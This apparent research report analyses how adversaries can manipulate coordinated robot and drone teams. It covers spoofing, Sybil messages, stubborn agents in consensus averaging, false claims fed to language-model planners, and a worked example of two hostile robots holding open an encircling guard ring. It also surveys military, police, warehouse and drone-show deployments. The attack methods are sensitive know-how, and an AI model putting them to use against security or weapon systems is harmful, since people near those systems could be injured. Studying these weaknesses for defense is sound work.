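# Adversarial Manipulation of Robot and Drone Teams in Encirclement, Security and Maneuver

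## How robot teams coordinate and where an adversary can enter

A robot team is a group of robots or drones whose movements depend on one another. Examples include drones that hold a formation, ground robots that divide a building among themselves to search it, and patrol boats that space themselves around a harbor. Engineers call a large team with little or no central control a swarm. A fleet is a large number of machines that one operator runs or one server controls, whether or not they adjust to each other, so a thousand delivery robots that never exchange messages are a fleet but not a team.

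In encirclement, robots spread around a target to watch, protect or trap it. Other teams guard a site or maneuver against an opponent. In each task, a robot's correct position depends on where the others are, so an adversary who corrupts that information can misdirect robots without tampering with them. The usual control methods offer little protection against this by themselves. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a survey of resilient multi-robot systems, notes that cooperative control algorithms rely on the assumption that every member cooperates.

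### The coordination loop

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, divide the work of a distributed drone team into four steps that repeat throughout a flight. Each drone first reads its sensors to find its position and velocity. It then exchanges these values with the other drones by radio. Next, it computes how far away each neighbor is and how fast that distance is changing. Finally, it uses these results and its goals to choose its next movement, without waiting for orders from a central controller.

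The last step balances goals that often conflict. The drone has to move toward its destination, keep a minimum distance from obstacles and other drones, and stay close enough to the team to preserve the formation. Each goal produces a partial velocity, an arrow with a direction and a length, and the control program adds the arrows together. *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, by Jung, Ahad and colleagues, describes the same addition in a team of four drones that carry one object on strings. Designers tune the weights of the goals for ordinary conditions. Because the program simply adds the arrows, obstacle avoidance has no absolute priority, and if the other arrows are long enough, the total points straight at the obstacle.

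An example with invented figures shows how one drone's position error can push another toward an obstacle. Suppose a drone should stay 10 meters from its neighbor, and its formation rule adds 0.1 meters per second toward the neighbor for every meter of excess distance. The neighbor is 10 meters away, but an 8-meter error in its satellite receiver makes it report a position 18 meters away, so the rule adds 0.8 meters per second. If the drone was moving away from an obstacle at 0.6 meters per second in the opposite direction, it now drifts toward the obstacle at 0.2 meters per second, even though its own sensors work perfectly.

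For a drone flying alone, the same 8 meters would usually be harmless. Yao and colleagues point out that most defenses built for single drones ignore deviations of up to about 10 meters because they look like normal GPS inaccuracy. In a team, one drone sends the error to the next, which uses it as an input, so position spoofing in a swarm can cause collisions between drones that the attacker did not target.

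### Central scripts, local rules and learned policies

In the most centralized design, one computer plans all the movements, sometimes before takeoff, and each machine follows its part of the plan instead of running that loop. The machines barely react to each other, so one misbehaving machine has little effect on the rest. Yao and colleagues call the central computer a single point of failure. An adversary who alters the plan can change every flight path in it.

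A team that coordinates through local rules needs no central controller. Every robot runs the same short program on what it senses and hears nearby, and the group's behavior emerges from many such decisions. The team can keep working after losing a member and can operate where no communication infrastructure exists, which is why Jung and colleagues expect long-distance military missions and large searches to depend on autonomous control. The drawback is that every neighbor can influence a robot's decisions. Many of these rules are also published, so an adversary can study them and run them in a simulator.

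In the third design, each robot's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, is a trained neural network. The robots practice together, usually in simulation, and a shared reward reinforces the joint behavior that works. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the common arrangement, in which training uses information about the whole situation but each robot in operation acts on its own observations alone. Many such teams exchange no messages, but the robots still affect one another because each reacts to what it sees the others do. Li and colleagues also assume that the policies stay fixed once deployed, so a weakness in them persists until someone retrains the team. An adversarial policy exploits such a weakness through ordinary-looking actions that it has been trained to choose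 because they make other robots act badly.

Newer systems use large language models as planners. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements: robots that plan through dialogue with each other, robots that discuss an initial central plan, and a central planner that revises its plan after feedback from the robots. False claims led to unsafe actions under all three. The study left out purely central planning, in which the robots do not talk to one another, because it gives a false claim no natural path from robot to robot. Centralizing the planning therefore helps only if the central planner stops accepting the robots' claims without checking them.

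### Consensus as repeated averaging

Before a team can act together, its members often have to agree on a number: a heading, a speed, a meeting point, an estimate of where the target is. The standard method is consensus by averaging. Wehbe and Williams (2022), in *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning*, give the rule in its general form:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢᵢ xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

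Here xᵢ(t) is robot i's value in round t, the sum runs over its neighbors j, and the weights w are positive and add up to one. Each robot replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbors' values. In the best-known special case, a 1995 model by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, every agent takes the plain average of its own heading and those of all agents within a fixed radius.

Averaging leads the robots to agree because an average can never fall outside the values that went into it, so the gap between the highest and lowest heading in the team cannot grow. Li and Wang use this in *Multi-agent coordination using nearest-neighbor rules* to prove that the gap closes completely as long as the links that keep recurring connect the whole team, even if the robots are never all in contact at once. Lee and Panagou (2025) state a similar guarantee in *Distributed Resilience-Aware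 Control in Multi-Robot Networks* and add that it no longer holds once some robots misbehave.

Three robots, A, B and C, have headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees. Each receives the others' headings and weights all three values equally. If they all follow this averaging rule, each computes (0 + 30 + 90) / 3 = 40, so they agree on 40 degrees after one round. But C could instead ignore the rule and report 90 degrees every time.

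| Round | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C (never changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0° | 30.0° | 90° |
| 1 | 40.0° | 40.0° | 90° |
| 2 | 56.7° | 56.7° | 90° |
| 3 | 67.8° | 67.8° | 90° |
| 5 | 80.1° | 80.1° | 90° |
| 10 | 88.7° | 88.7° | 90° |

From round 1 onward, A and B each compute (2x + 90) / 3, where x is their shared heading, which removes one third of the remaining distance to 90 each round. Their starting headings have no influence on where they end up. Giving C a smaller weight only slows this down. At a weight of one tenth, A and B still cover nine tenths of the distance in about 22 rounds. A single wrong report would have done much less damage, because the averaging would have diluted it and then settled, but C repeats its report every round.

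Researchers in opinion dynamics call C a stubborn agent. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves that everyone else's opinion converges to that agent's. Wehbe and Williams apply this to robots, where one misbehaving member can drive the consensus to any value. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) shows that two stubborn agents with different values make agreement impossible, although the other agents typically still settle on some value. In the example, if A held 0 degrees and C held 90, B would settle at 45. An adversary who controls two robots could therefore, in principle, split a team instead of steering it.

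Li and Wang also analyze teams with a leader, which keeps its heading while the rest follow, and the mathematics is the same. Robots using the averaging rule cannot distinguish a leader from an impostor, so they can be misled even when the rule works as designed. Discarding extreme values before averaging can restore agreement among the honest robots, but only if the team has enough links between its members.

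Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher version on real robots in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*. Five honest robots tried to agree on a heading while three malicious ones each invented two extra identities, so nine malicious identities outnumbered five honest ones. Without protection, all the robots quickly adopted the malicious heading and crashed. The attackers had far more weight in this experiment than C has in the table, so the result confirms the mechanism but does not show that one malicious robot would have been enough on that hardware.

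### Five points of entry

A compromised member is a legitimate team member that an adversary now controls. This is the strongest position for an adversary, because the member's messages carry a valid name. It requires access to only one machine or its cryptographic keys. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) lists several ways to get the keys, including a downed drone, the supply chain, an insider and careless wireless provisioning. It adds that someone who has a key but no suitable aircraft can impersonate the drone by radio alone. The attacker needs only modest knowledge. Huang and colleagues assume he knows the captured robot's observations, task and message format, plus whatever he can infer about the rest. Engineers who design defenses use the term "Byzantine robot" for a member that may behave or report arbitrarily through fault or malice. Lee and Panagou assume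 that a malicious robot moves like the others and lies only in its reports, since odd movement could expose it.

An outside robot manipulates the team without joining it, by moving nearby and provoking its reactions. The only physical requirements are a robot and access to the space within the team's sensor range, but the adversary also needs to know a good deal about the team. Jung and colleagues and *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) both assume an adversary who knows the mission and the control algorithm but cannot touch the team's hardware or software. Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because a drone that gives way to any nearby object will also give way to a hostile one.

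The adversary can also deceive a robot without breaking into it. Spoofing means sending a false sensor signal, such as a false satellite position, that the receiver accepts as real. Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so the receiver has no built-in way to check them. In the attack that Yao and colleagues describe, the adversary must reach a single drone's receiver by radio and know the control algorithm, the team's route and the location of an obstacle on it. The adversary cannot read or change the messages between drones but does not need to, because the deceived drone passes on the false position in a properly encrypted message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also mentions ultrasonic and laser distance sensors, through which an adversary can falsify the measured distance between two machines. Jamming, which drowns a signal in noise until the receiver loses it,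 requires much less knowledge but gives less control. The jammed robot falls back on its fail-safe, the behavior programmed for a loss of position, communication or control, such as hovering, landing or returning.

An adversary can send false messages over the team's radio links. Kaminsky and colleagues distinguish attacks on a link, where the adversary inserts or replays messages under a real robot's name, from attacks on a node, such as a Sybil attack, in which one machine poses as many. The adversary must know the message format and be within radio range, or control a machine that is. If the links are unencrypted, he can learn a lot by listening. In simulations from *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), one compromised drone received every message within range and used them to invent teammates that claimed parts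 of a building and reported walls that did not exist. With eight of these phantoms, the honest drones left an average of 25 percent of a map unexplored, and 45 percent in offices. Signing every message would block the phantoms, but not false messages that a valid member sends under its own name. Robots that take spoken or written instructions can also be deceived through those instructions. Huang and colleagues describe an outsider who can talk to only one exposed robot and relies on it to repeat his claim to the others, which might reject the claim from a stranger but accept it as an update from a teammate.

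The fifth route is through the fleet's software or server. The adversary needs stolen credentials or a software flaw, and a network or radio connection to the affected system. They barely need to know the coordination rules, because they issue commands instead of provoking reactions. For the same reason, this route also works on fleets whose machines do not respond to each other. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) describes a related attack on the link between a drone and its ground station, where an intruder positioned between the two can insert commands or block real ones. Kaminsky and colleagues report that penetration testers have obtained full administrative access to several commercial robots made by the Chinese company Unitree.

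An adversary may combine routes. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists intrusion that spreads from one drone to the next over several hops among the serious risks to swarms, along with GPS spoofing and insiders.

### Four grades of evidence

The strength of the evidence for these attacks varies widely, so it helps to grade each claim. In a confirmed attack, a hostile party disrupted or took over machines in actual use, and evidence beyond the attacker's own claim supports the account. In a hardware demonstration, researchers or authorized testers produced the effect on real machines under conditions they controlled. The Unitree break-ins are hardware demonstrations because testers carried them out. So is the attack by Li and colleagues, who present it as the first success against "real world robot swarms", by which they mean physical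 robots in an experiment rather than a deployed swarm.

A simulation shows that the attack follows from the control rules as the researchers modeled them. This can be strong evidence about an algorithm's logic but weak evidence about how the attack would work outdoors in wind. Mahesh and colleagues, for example, give their simulated drones exact position data at all times, which real drones do not have.

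This report grades each claim separately, even when several come from the same publication. Jung and colleagues found 42 logic flaws in four swarm algorithms through simulated missions, and the developers acknowledged all of them. The team then reproduced one crash with real drones in a laboratory. That crash counts as a hardware demonstration, while flaws seen only in simulation keep the lower grade. Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, likewise tested false data on two simulators and on small Crazyflie drones.

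The last grade, accident, covers failures with no established adversary, such as a software fault, a lost signal or a bad launch file. An accident can show how a disrupted fleet falls, blocks a road or hits a bystander, but not whether an attacker could cause the disruption.

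## Where robot and drone teams are deployed

A group of robots or drones is a team, rather than a fleet, if a change in one machine's position would change how the others move. An adversary who deceives one machine can move the rest only if the group is a team. Robots in an automated warehouse are a team because the traffic software steers them around one that has stalled, whereas each drone in a light show flies a path that designers computed beforehand. Companies sell many products as swarms, and armies order drones by the tens of thousands, but machines sold under that label or in those numbers do not necessarily react to one another.

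Many systems that sound deployed have only been ordered or tested. A system is fielded if its owner uses it for routine work, tested if it has run only in trials, and announced if it has only been ordered, planned or promised.

### American attack drones

The Drone Dominance Program is the Pentagon's $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap drones that destroy themselves as they strike. Soldiers test competing models in rounds called Gauntlets, and the winning companies receive orders. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027. It plans to buy about 60,000 of them from the winners of the second round, held in Colorado in late summer 2026.

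Deliveries lag far behind orders. In June 2026, officials said they had ordered 30,000 drones after the first round, accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) put the orders at only 20,000, because one winner had not yet received its contract. It reported that manufacturers had shipped about 2,960 drones, of which the Pentagon had formally accepted 1,040. The difference of 1,920 is consistent with MeriTalk's figure of nearly 2,000. So about 3,000 drones had left the factories by early June, a tenth of what officials said they had ordered.

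The program has not yet required these drones to work together. Swarm Defense (2026), one of the competing companies, says the first round tested drones individually, while the third and fourth will require one operator to control several at once. The third round should begin in early 2027. Until then, a large order, such as the one for 14,000 drones that Neros (2026) announced in September for more than $100 million, is evidence only of a large fleet, not of drones working as a team.

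The Kiwi, a small quadcopter made by Swarm Defense in Michigan, comes closer to a team. The Pentagon has ordered 4,000 of them, with munitions, for at least $25 million, according to Shephard Media's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom*, which calls the purchase a prototype delivery order. Harper confirms that the company placed fifth in the long-range category of the second round but gives no order size. The Kiwi therefore counts as announced until soldiers use it routinely.

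According to the company's description, reported in *Пентагон заказал 4000 дронов-камикадзе Kiwi для массовых атак* (Antipov, 2026), the operator picks a target and authorizes the attack. Software then plots the routes, keeps the drones apart in the air and helps guide them through the final approach. The company claims that one person can handle at least five Kiwis after a few hours of training, and that other versions of the software let one operator coordinate up to 1,000 drones. Antipov notes that the order doesn't mean American forces will launch groups of that size.

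Swarm Defense says its software, which grew out of eight years of drone shows, prevents collisions by adjusting paths in real time. If so, the position of one Kiwi drone can change the path of another, and the drones act as a team during the flight even though they share an operator. In principle, an attacker could exploit this by making one drone report a false position, interfering with the control link, or compromising the operator's software. The company also offers a fiber-optic cable, which replaces the radio link between drone and operator but doesn't protect against false positions. The operator approves the target but not every turn, so the drones could take a bad route without the operator deciding on it. People near the target and along the route would be at risk, including the soldiers who launch the drones.

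A more tightly coupled system has only been tested. L3Harris (2026), an American defense contractor, reported in July that it had flown its electronic warfare network with Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software. One aircraft detected and characterized an unknown radio threat and shared the result. Hivemind then sent the aircraft behind it through a safer zone, with no human input. The companies had run the same combination in simulation in February, and they describe the July flight, on a live test range, as the first. This account comes only from the companies, which give the number of aircraft as "multiple".

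The aircraft are linked through the threat report, so the lead aircraft's assessment of the radio environment determines where the others fly. A deceptive signal or a false report from a compromised member could in principle have the same effect as a real threat.

### Ukraine's small strike groups

The best evidence of coupled drones in combat comes from Ukraine, but the groups are small. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on software from the Ukrainian-American company Swarmer. An operation typically involves three drones. By September 2025, some units had launched eight at once, and testers had reached 25.

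An operator marks a search area and orders an attack once the drones have found the target. One drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The others carry the bombs and determine among themselves which one attacks first and exactly when to release them. If one drone runs low on battery, the group adapts. Three people run the operation (a planner, a navigator and an operator), whereas a conventional one would need nine. The drones communicate over short distances, which makes them harder to jam, but at one stage they exchanged so many messages that they overloaded their own network.

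In *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, a 2026 AFP report in Kyiv Post, Swarmer's American chief executive describes two modes that leave different decisions to humans. The software can bring several drones to an area, where pilots take over and engage by hand, or operators can select the targets and leave the strike to the drones. He says the technology is not ready to judge what counts as a valid target. A company representative interviewed by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the Ukrainian arms industry, compared the search area to a "kill box" in NATO doctrine, a zone in which the person who assigns the mission must make sure there are no civilians. That safeguard works only if the drones stay inside the zone, which requires them to determine their position accurately.

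Sources disagree about how widely drone teams are used. Swarmer (2026) claims more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 and a contract for over 16,000 software licenses. But the head of Ukraine's Defense AI Center told AFP that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase", and the deputy commander-in-chief said existing projects were growing but not large-scale. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, finds no use "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields.

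These statements can all be true. A mission flown with Swarmer's software does not necessarily involve drones coordinating an attack, because pilots may take over on arrival. Some of the licenses cover only the operating system, not the company's AI software. It seems that small groups of drones have fought, that the software has spread further than the group tactics, and that nobody has independently confirmed the company's mission count. RUSI suggests that most of what armies call swarms today would be more modestly described as one operator with many platforms.

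In principle, an adversary could use nearly all the points of entry against a Swarmer group. The scout's observations guide the other drones, so an adversary could mislead them by deceiving or capturing the scout. The drones also depend on messages from one another. Because they operate on a front line, an adversary can get close to them and recover wreckage.

Ukraine also uses a looser form of drone team to deliver supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly to a designated point without GPS. The operator marks an area on a map, the system calculates routes that keep the drones apart, and the operator takes manual control of each drone in the final minutes. UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies*, which relays the ministry's account, reports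 that the Da Vinci's Wolves assault battalion was among the first regular users and doubled its deliveries in a month.

This is closer to a central script than to a team. The ministry's claim that the drones are invulnerable to electronic warfare is too strong. Flying without GPS makes satellite spoofing irrelevant, but the ministry itself credits secure communications with keeping the drones oriented, so the radio link still matters. One intruder could also reach every drone in the group through the shared control interface. The troops waiting for the cargo are the most exposed if a drone goes astray.

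Large numbers of drones cause the most confusion about what counts as a team. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb struck Russian bombers in 2025 with 117 partly autonomous drones, and RUSI calls it swarm-like. Russia and Iran launch long-range Shahed drones in salvos, and Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* says the power of these salvos is in their numbers. A salvo can saturate air defenses without the drones communicating with each other. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), the Ukrainian military expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi says that newer Russian drones change routes in flight using mesh links, in which each drone relays radio traffic for others. That would make them a team, but one expert's statement is weak evidence that they do this.

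Reports of ground robot teams call for the same caution. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* describes 28 armed Ukrainian robots in one attack in November 2026. The number comes from Russian sources, and each robot may have had its own driver rather than working as part of a robot team.

### Israeli surveillance drones

Israel has fielded a coupled system on much larger aircraft. *Comment les drones israéliens génèrent des cibles au-dessus de Gaza* (Benjakob, 2026) describes internal army documents, obtained by the newspaper Haaretz, about Israel's main fleet of several dozen surveillance and strike drones. The army has flown these drones, the Hermes 450 and Hermes 900, over Gaza and Lebanon. A computer on board one drone runs a system called Server in the Sky, which analyzes camera and sensor data, classifies possible targets,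 and either tracks them or passes them to a command center, air force pilots or ground troops.

The same system divides surveillance of an area among the drones and shifts work between them to keep the view continuous. When clouds or other obstructions block one camera, another drone may take over. A gap in one aircraft's view can therefore change what another aircraft does, which meets the test for a team. The drones are less tightly coupled than in a formation, so a false report about coverage would send a drone to the wrong place rather than into its neighbor. The more serious danger comes from how the army uses the surveillance, which is to direct fire in places where civilians live. In principle, an adversary could manipulate the system through its sensors, the links between aircraft, or the software that assigns the tasks.

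Israel's ground forces have far more drones and much less coordination between them. An officer quoted in Ynetnews' *Israel builds drone 'micro air force' in a fight against Hezbollah* says they have tens of thousands, with thousands in the air at any moment. Soldiers must qualify on simple reconnaissance drones before they may fly armed ones. These operators make the decisions, so an adversary who deceives one drone does not automatically deceive the others. The military has announced a branch for unmanned systems and AI but has not yet opened it. The chief of staff ordered its inauguration for Hanukkah, according to World Israel News' *IDF launches new unit dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* (2026).

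### Boats that guard a ship

The clearest example of a robotic guard ring dates from August 2014, when the US Navy's Office of Naval Research used 13 small boats to escort a larger ship on the James River in Virginia. Some boats drove themselves and others were remotely controlled. Several left the escort to surround a vessel playing the enemy when it appeared. The self-driving boats shared sensor data and chose their own routes, while a human controlled the decision to fire.

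A second demonstration followed in 2016 in the lower Chesapeake Bay. Four boats patrolled an area, and when an unknown vessel entered, they decided together which of them would investigate while the others continued the patrol, so their actions were fully coupled. An outside robot could exploit this coupling, because an intruder's movement determines which boats leave their posts. An attacker could also give the boats false positions or insert false messages between them. Such attacks would endanger the escorted ship and its crew, along with other traffic in a busy harbor.

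Neither demonstration shows that a navy routinely uses such rings. The US Navy formed a squadron for small uncrewed boats in 2024, but a squadron can operate many boats without having them coordinate. Combat use has involved raids rather than escort. RUSI notes that small drones launched from Ukrainian uncrewed boats have destroyed Russian air defenses.

Mixed teams of drones and ground robots for guarding a coast exist only as designs. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes a coastal surveillance case in which radar, radio, acoustic and visual evidence must agree within a short time, and a supervisor must then authorize the mission, before the robots act. The proposal matters here mainly because it treats spoofing and hacked software as normal operating conditions, which the guard ring demonstrations of 2014 and 2016 were not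 meant to test.

### Police and site security

Police drones at the 2026 World Cup are mostly a fleet rather than a security team. The New York Police Department sends drones to emergency calls, gunshot alerts and protests. sUAS News' *Drone as first responder?* (2026) reports 2,595 operations in the first three months of 2026, before the tournament. That is about 29 flights a day, nearly half of them over Brooklyn, and the number of aircraft is not given by this figure.

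The department sends a drone to an address in response to a call or an alert, although the manufacturer, Skydio, promised World Cup host cities "autonomous patrols at scale". The drone may fly much of the way by itself, but it does not have to react to other police drones. People decide what deserves a response and what to do about the video. The Federal Aviation Administration has allowed the department to fly drones beyond the operator's sight across much of the city, which makes the operator more dependent on the radio link and the drone's own navigation.

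The obvious concern is the safety of crowds. One of the department's drones fell near an official fan zone during the tournament and its battery caught fire, though nobody was hurt and there is no evidence of an attack. In principle, an adversary could have the greatest effect by breaking into the shared system, because it connects many drones and feeds their video into the department's wider surveillance network. Spoofing or jamming would normally affect only the drones within range of the signal.

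A drone that guards a private site usually waits in a dock, takes off on a schedule or after an alarm, and streams video to a guard. Several such drones at one site are a fleet rather than a team unless one changes its patrol in response to another's position. Some products offer that kind of handover, so the number of drones at a site is a poor guide to whether they work as a team.

### Drone shows

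The largest groups of drones in the air are among the least coupled. In October 2026 the Chinese company DAMODA and the American company Sky Elements flew 10,183 drones in a single figure over Texas. *How a spectacular aerial show brought Chinese drone tech to the fore* (Li, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, also gives a total of 71,207 flights over three days, which counts the same drones again each time they took off. Both numbers set Guinness World Records.

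According to Li, the designers converted three-dimensional animations into flight paths, one for each drone. They ran the animation repeatedly in simulation to check that the drones kept a safe distance apart. A control system coordinates the flights during the show. The safety of the formation thus depends on every drone being in its planned position at the right time. If a drone drifts, its neighbors continue along their own paths because they have no rule for avoiding it.

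An outside robot therefore cannot lure the formation anywhere. As with any central script, the main points of entry for an attacker are the plan and the control system, but all the drones also rely on precise positioning. Jamming or spoofing could disturb many of them at once because they fly close together and use the same signals. Humans make most of their decisions before takeoff, when they approve the animation, and afterward can do little more than stop the show. Organizers keep a distance between the flight area and the audience, which may number in the thousands, but accidents at earlier shows have still injured people.

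Drone show software can also be the starting point for a real team. Swarm Defense grew out of a drone show company, Firefly, and now markets real-time collision avoidance as its main military advantage. This changes the security problem, because drones that adjust their paths in flight depend on information about one another that a scripted show doesn't need.

### Warehouse robots

Warehouses hold by far the largest number of coordinated robots. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, across more than 300 sites. That total includes robot arms and several kinds of vehicles. A team is limited to a single building, where hundreds or thousands of wheeled robots may carry shelves across one floor.

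Central traffic software usually controls these robots. It assigns each robot a task, reserves a path for it and holds back any other robot that would cross that path. When a robot stops or an object falls onto the floor, the software reroutes the traffic. The British company Ocado uses a similar principle for grocery robots that run on top of a storage grid and pass very close to one another. The robots hardly need to communicate with each other, but they still form a centrally controlled team because each one's movement depends on where the others are. One stalled robot can therefore delay many others.

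People do little to direct the robots' individual movements. Workers pick goods at stations around the edge of the robot area, and technicians enter it to clear faults, typically after the system has stopped or slowed the nearby robots. Newer models that drive among workers rely more on their own obstacle sensors. A fire or a long stoppage in one large building can interrupt deliveries of goods for a whole region.

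Indoor robots that locate themselves by floor markers avoid one common problem, reliance on satellite positions. In principle, the main point of entry for an attacker is the traffic server. A compromised robot could also mislead the planner by reporting a false position, although the planner may detect this if a marker or another sensor contradicts the report. Sites that run the same software can have the same flaw, even though robots in different buildings never react to each other.

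### Teams and fleets compared

The table sorts the deployments by whether one machine's situation changes another's movement during operation. Status refers to late 2026.

| System | Status | Size | Link between machines | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coupled teams** | | | | |
| Ukrainian strike groups with Swarmer software | Fielded on a small scale | Usually 3; up to 8 reported by 2025 | Drones settle attack order and timing | Search area or target, and the order to attack |
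| Israeli Hermes drones | Fielded | Several dozen | Software shifts surveillance tasks between drones | Use of the resulting targets |
| Warehouse robots | Fielded | Hundreds or thousands in a large building | Central software reroutes traffic | Handling of faults |
| Kiwi attack drones | Announced | 4,000 ordered | Software keeps drones apart in flight, by the company's account | Target and permission to attack |
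| L3Harris and Shield AI aircraft | Tested | Several | One aircraft's threat data reroutes others | No part in the rerouting |
| US Navy guard boats | Tested in 2014 and 2016 | 13, then 4 | Boats share data and divide tasks | Use of weapons |
| **Fleets with a shared operator or plan** | | | | |
| Ukrainian cargo drones | Fielded | Groups, with one battalion among the first users | Common route plan made by the system | Delivery area and the final minutes of flight |
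| Israeli ground forces' small drones | Fielded | Tens of thousands | Coordination mainly through their operators | Flight and use of each drone |
| New York police drones | Fielded | 2,595 flights in the first quarter | Shared dispatch and video system | Which incidents need a response |
| Drone shows | Fielded | Up to 10,183 in one figure | Paths computed in advance | Approval of the script, and stopping the show |
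| First-round US attack drones | In delivery | About 3,000 shipped by June | The first round tested drones singly | Control of the individual drone |

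## Breaking an encirclement or guard ring

The boats that the US Navy tested as escorts had to stay spread around a ship to leave no side open. Engineers have published rules for this task in which each robot watches only the target and its nearest neighbors. Because no robot checks the whole ring, two hostile robots can keep a wide gap open while all the others find nothing wrong with their own positions.

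### How robots hold a ring

Franchi, Stegagno and Oriolo (2013), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Encirclement of a 3D Target with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance*, describe each robot's position by its distance ρ from the target and its angle φ around it. Two rules set how fast these values change:

rate of change of ρᵢ = a (ρ* − ρᵢ)

rate of change of φᵢ = ω + b (mᵢ − φᵢ)

Here ρ* is the desired distance, ω is the speed at which the whole ring rotates, mᵢ is the angle halfway between robot i's two neighbors, and a and b are positive constants that set how strongly the robot corrects errors. The first rule keeps the robot at the desired distance. The second moves it toward the middle of the space between its neighbors, so a robot with 20 degrees behind it and 40 degrees ahead speeds up until it has 30 on each side.

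When every robot does this, each gap moves toward the average of the two gaps beside it, until all the gaps are equal. The same averaging brings headings into agreement. Franchi and colleagues also prove that the smallest gap never shrinks. They tested the method in simulation with quadrotors, and on wheeled ground robots that used only their own sensors.

A more recent design needs neither radio messages nor satellite positions. In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026), three small drones circled a moving ground vehicle while a fourth played the attacker. Each defender adjusted its speed until the angles to its two neighbors were equal. The drones were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so a motion-capture system in the laboratory supplied the measurements, with artificial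 noise added.

Silveria and colleagues stress that drones can join or leave the ring during flight without disrupting the rule. This helps when a drone crashes, but it also means that the defenders will treat a hostile drone on the ring as another neighbor unless their sensors identify it as an enemy. The researchers assume that the drones can detect and recognize others, and do not design the system for doing so.

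An outside robot could also draw the defenders away. When an intruder crosses an outer boundary, the defenders leave the vehicle and surround the intruder, but they attack only if it crosses an inner boundary. An intruder that stayed between the two boundaries could in principle keep them busy while another approached the vehicle. The experiment had only one attacker, so it did not test this.

### An opening that no robot detects

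Two hostile robots can hold a ring open. In a hypothetical example, ten robots circle a target, and an adversary controls two neighboring ones. Without interference, all ten would settle 36 degrees apart. Instead, the hostile pair moves 90 degrees apart and keeps pace with the ring to hold that gap. The eight honest robots spread out evenly over the remaining 270 degrees, leaving nine gaps of 30 degrees, including those next to the hostile robots.

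Every honest robot, including the two next to the hostile pair, now has a 30-degree gap on each side. Each is already halfway between its neighbors, so the rule does not move it. The hostile robots act like two stubborn agents in a consensus. In a ring with a 50-meter radius, the opening is about 71 meters across, compared with 31 meters between neighbors in the undisturbed ring.

Franchi and colleagues also offer a version meant to limit how long such openings last at any point on the circle. The designer chooses an "escape window", the longest time that a point may go without a robot passing it. The robots do not know how many they are, so each one estimates the number from its own gaps and sets its speed to match. In the illustration, every honest robot would divide 360 by 30 and estimate that the ring has twelve robots. With an escape window of 10 seconds, they would circle at 3 degrees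 per second, and the opening would take 30 seconds to pass a point, three times the limit.

A robot that knows the size of its team has a better chance of noticing the opening. In the controller from *Safe Circumnavigation on Heterogeneous Orbits* (2026), each robot still interacts with only two neighbors, but it knows how many robots there are. In a team of ten it would expect gaps of 36 degrees, so a gap that stayed at 30 would be a warning sign. But someone has to correct the number whenever a robot drops out. Adding up all the gaps would also reveal the opening, because the honest robots can account for only 270 degrees. However, the robots would have to pool their measurements and trust each other's reports. If the hostile pair reported two nonexistent robots between them, the total would come to 360 again.

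The other robots space themselves evenly around a single hostile robot, so it cannot hold an opening merely by keeping its place, but it may be able to control the ring in other ways. In a third version of the controller, the robots agree on a speed among themselves, and Franchi and colleagues show that one robot can set that speed for all of them by adding a constant push. They also consider a team in which only one robot knows where the target is and the rest adopt its estimate through averaging. They present both as useful ways to lead a team, but an adversary who controlled the leading robot could stall the ring or center it on the wrong place.

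### The SHARKS simulations

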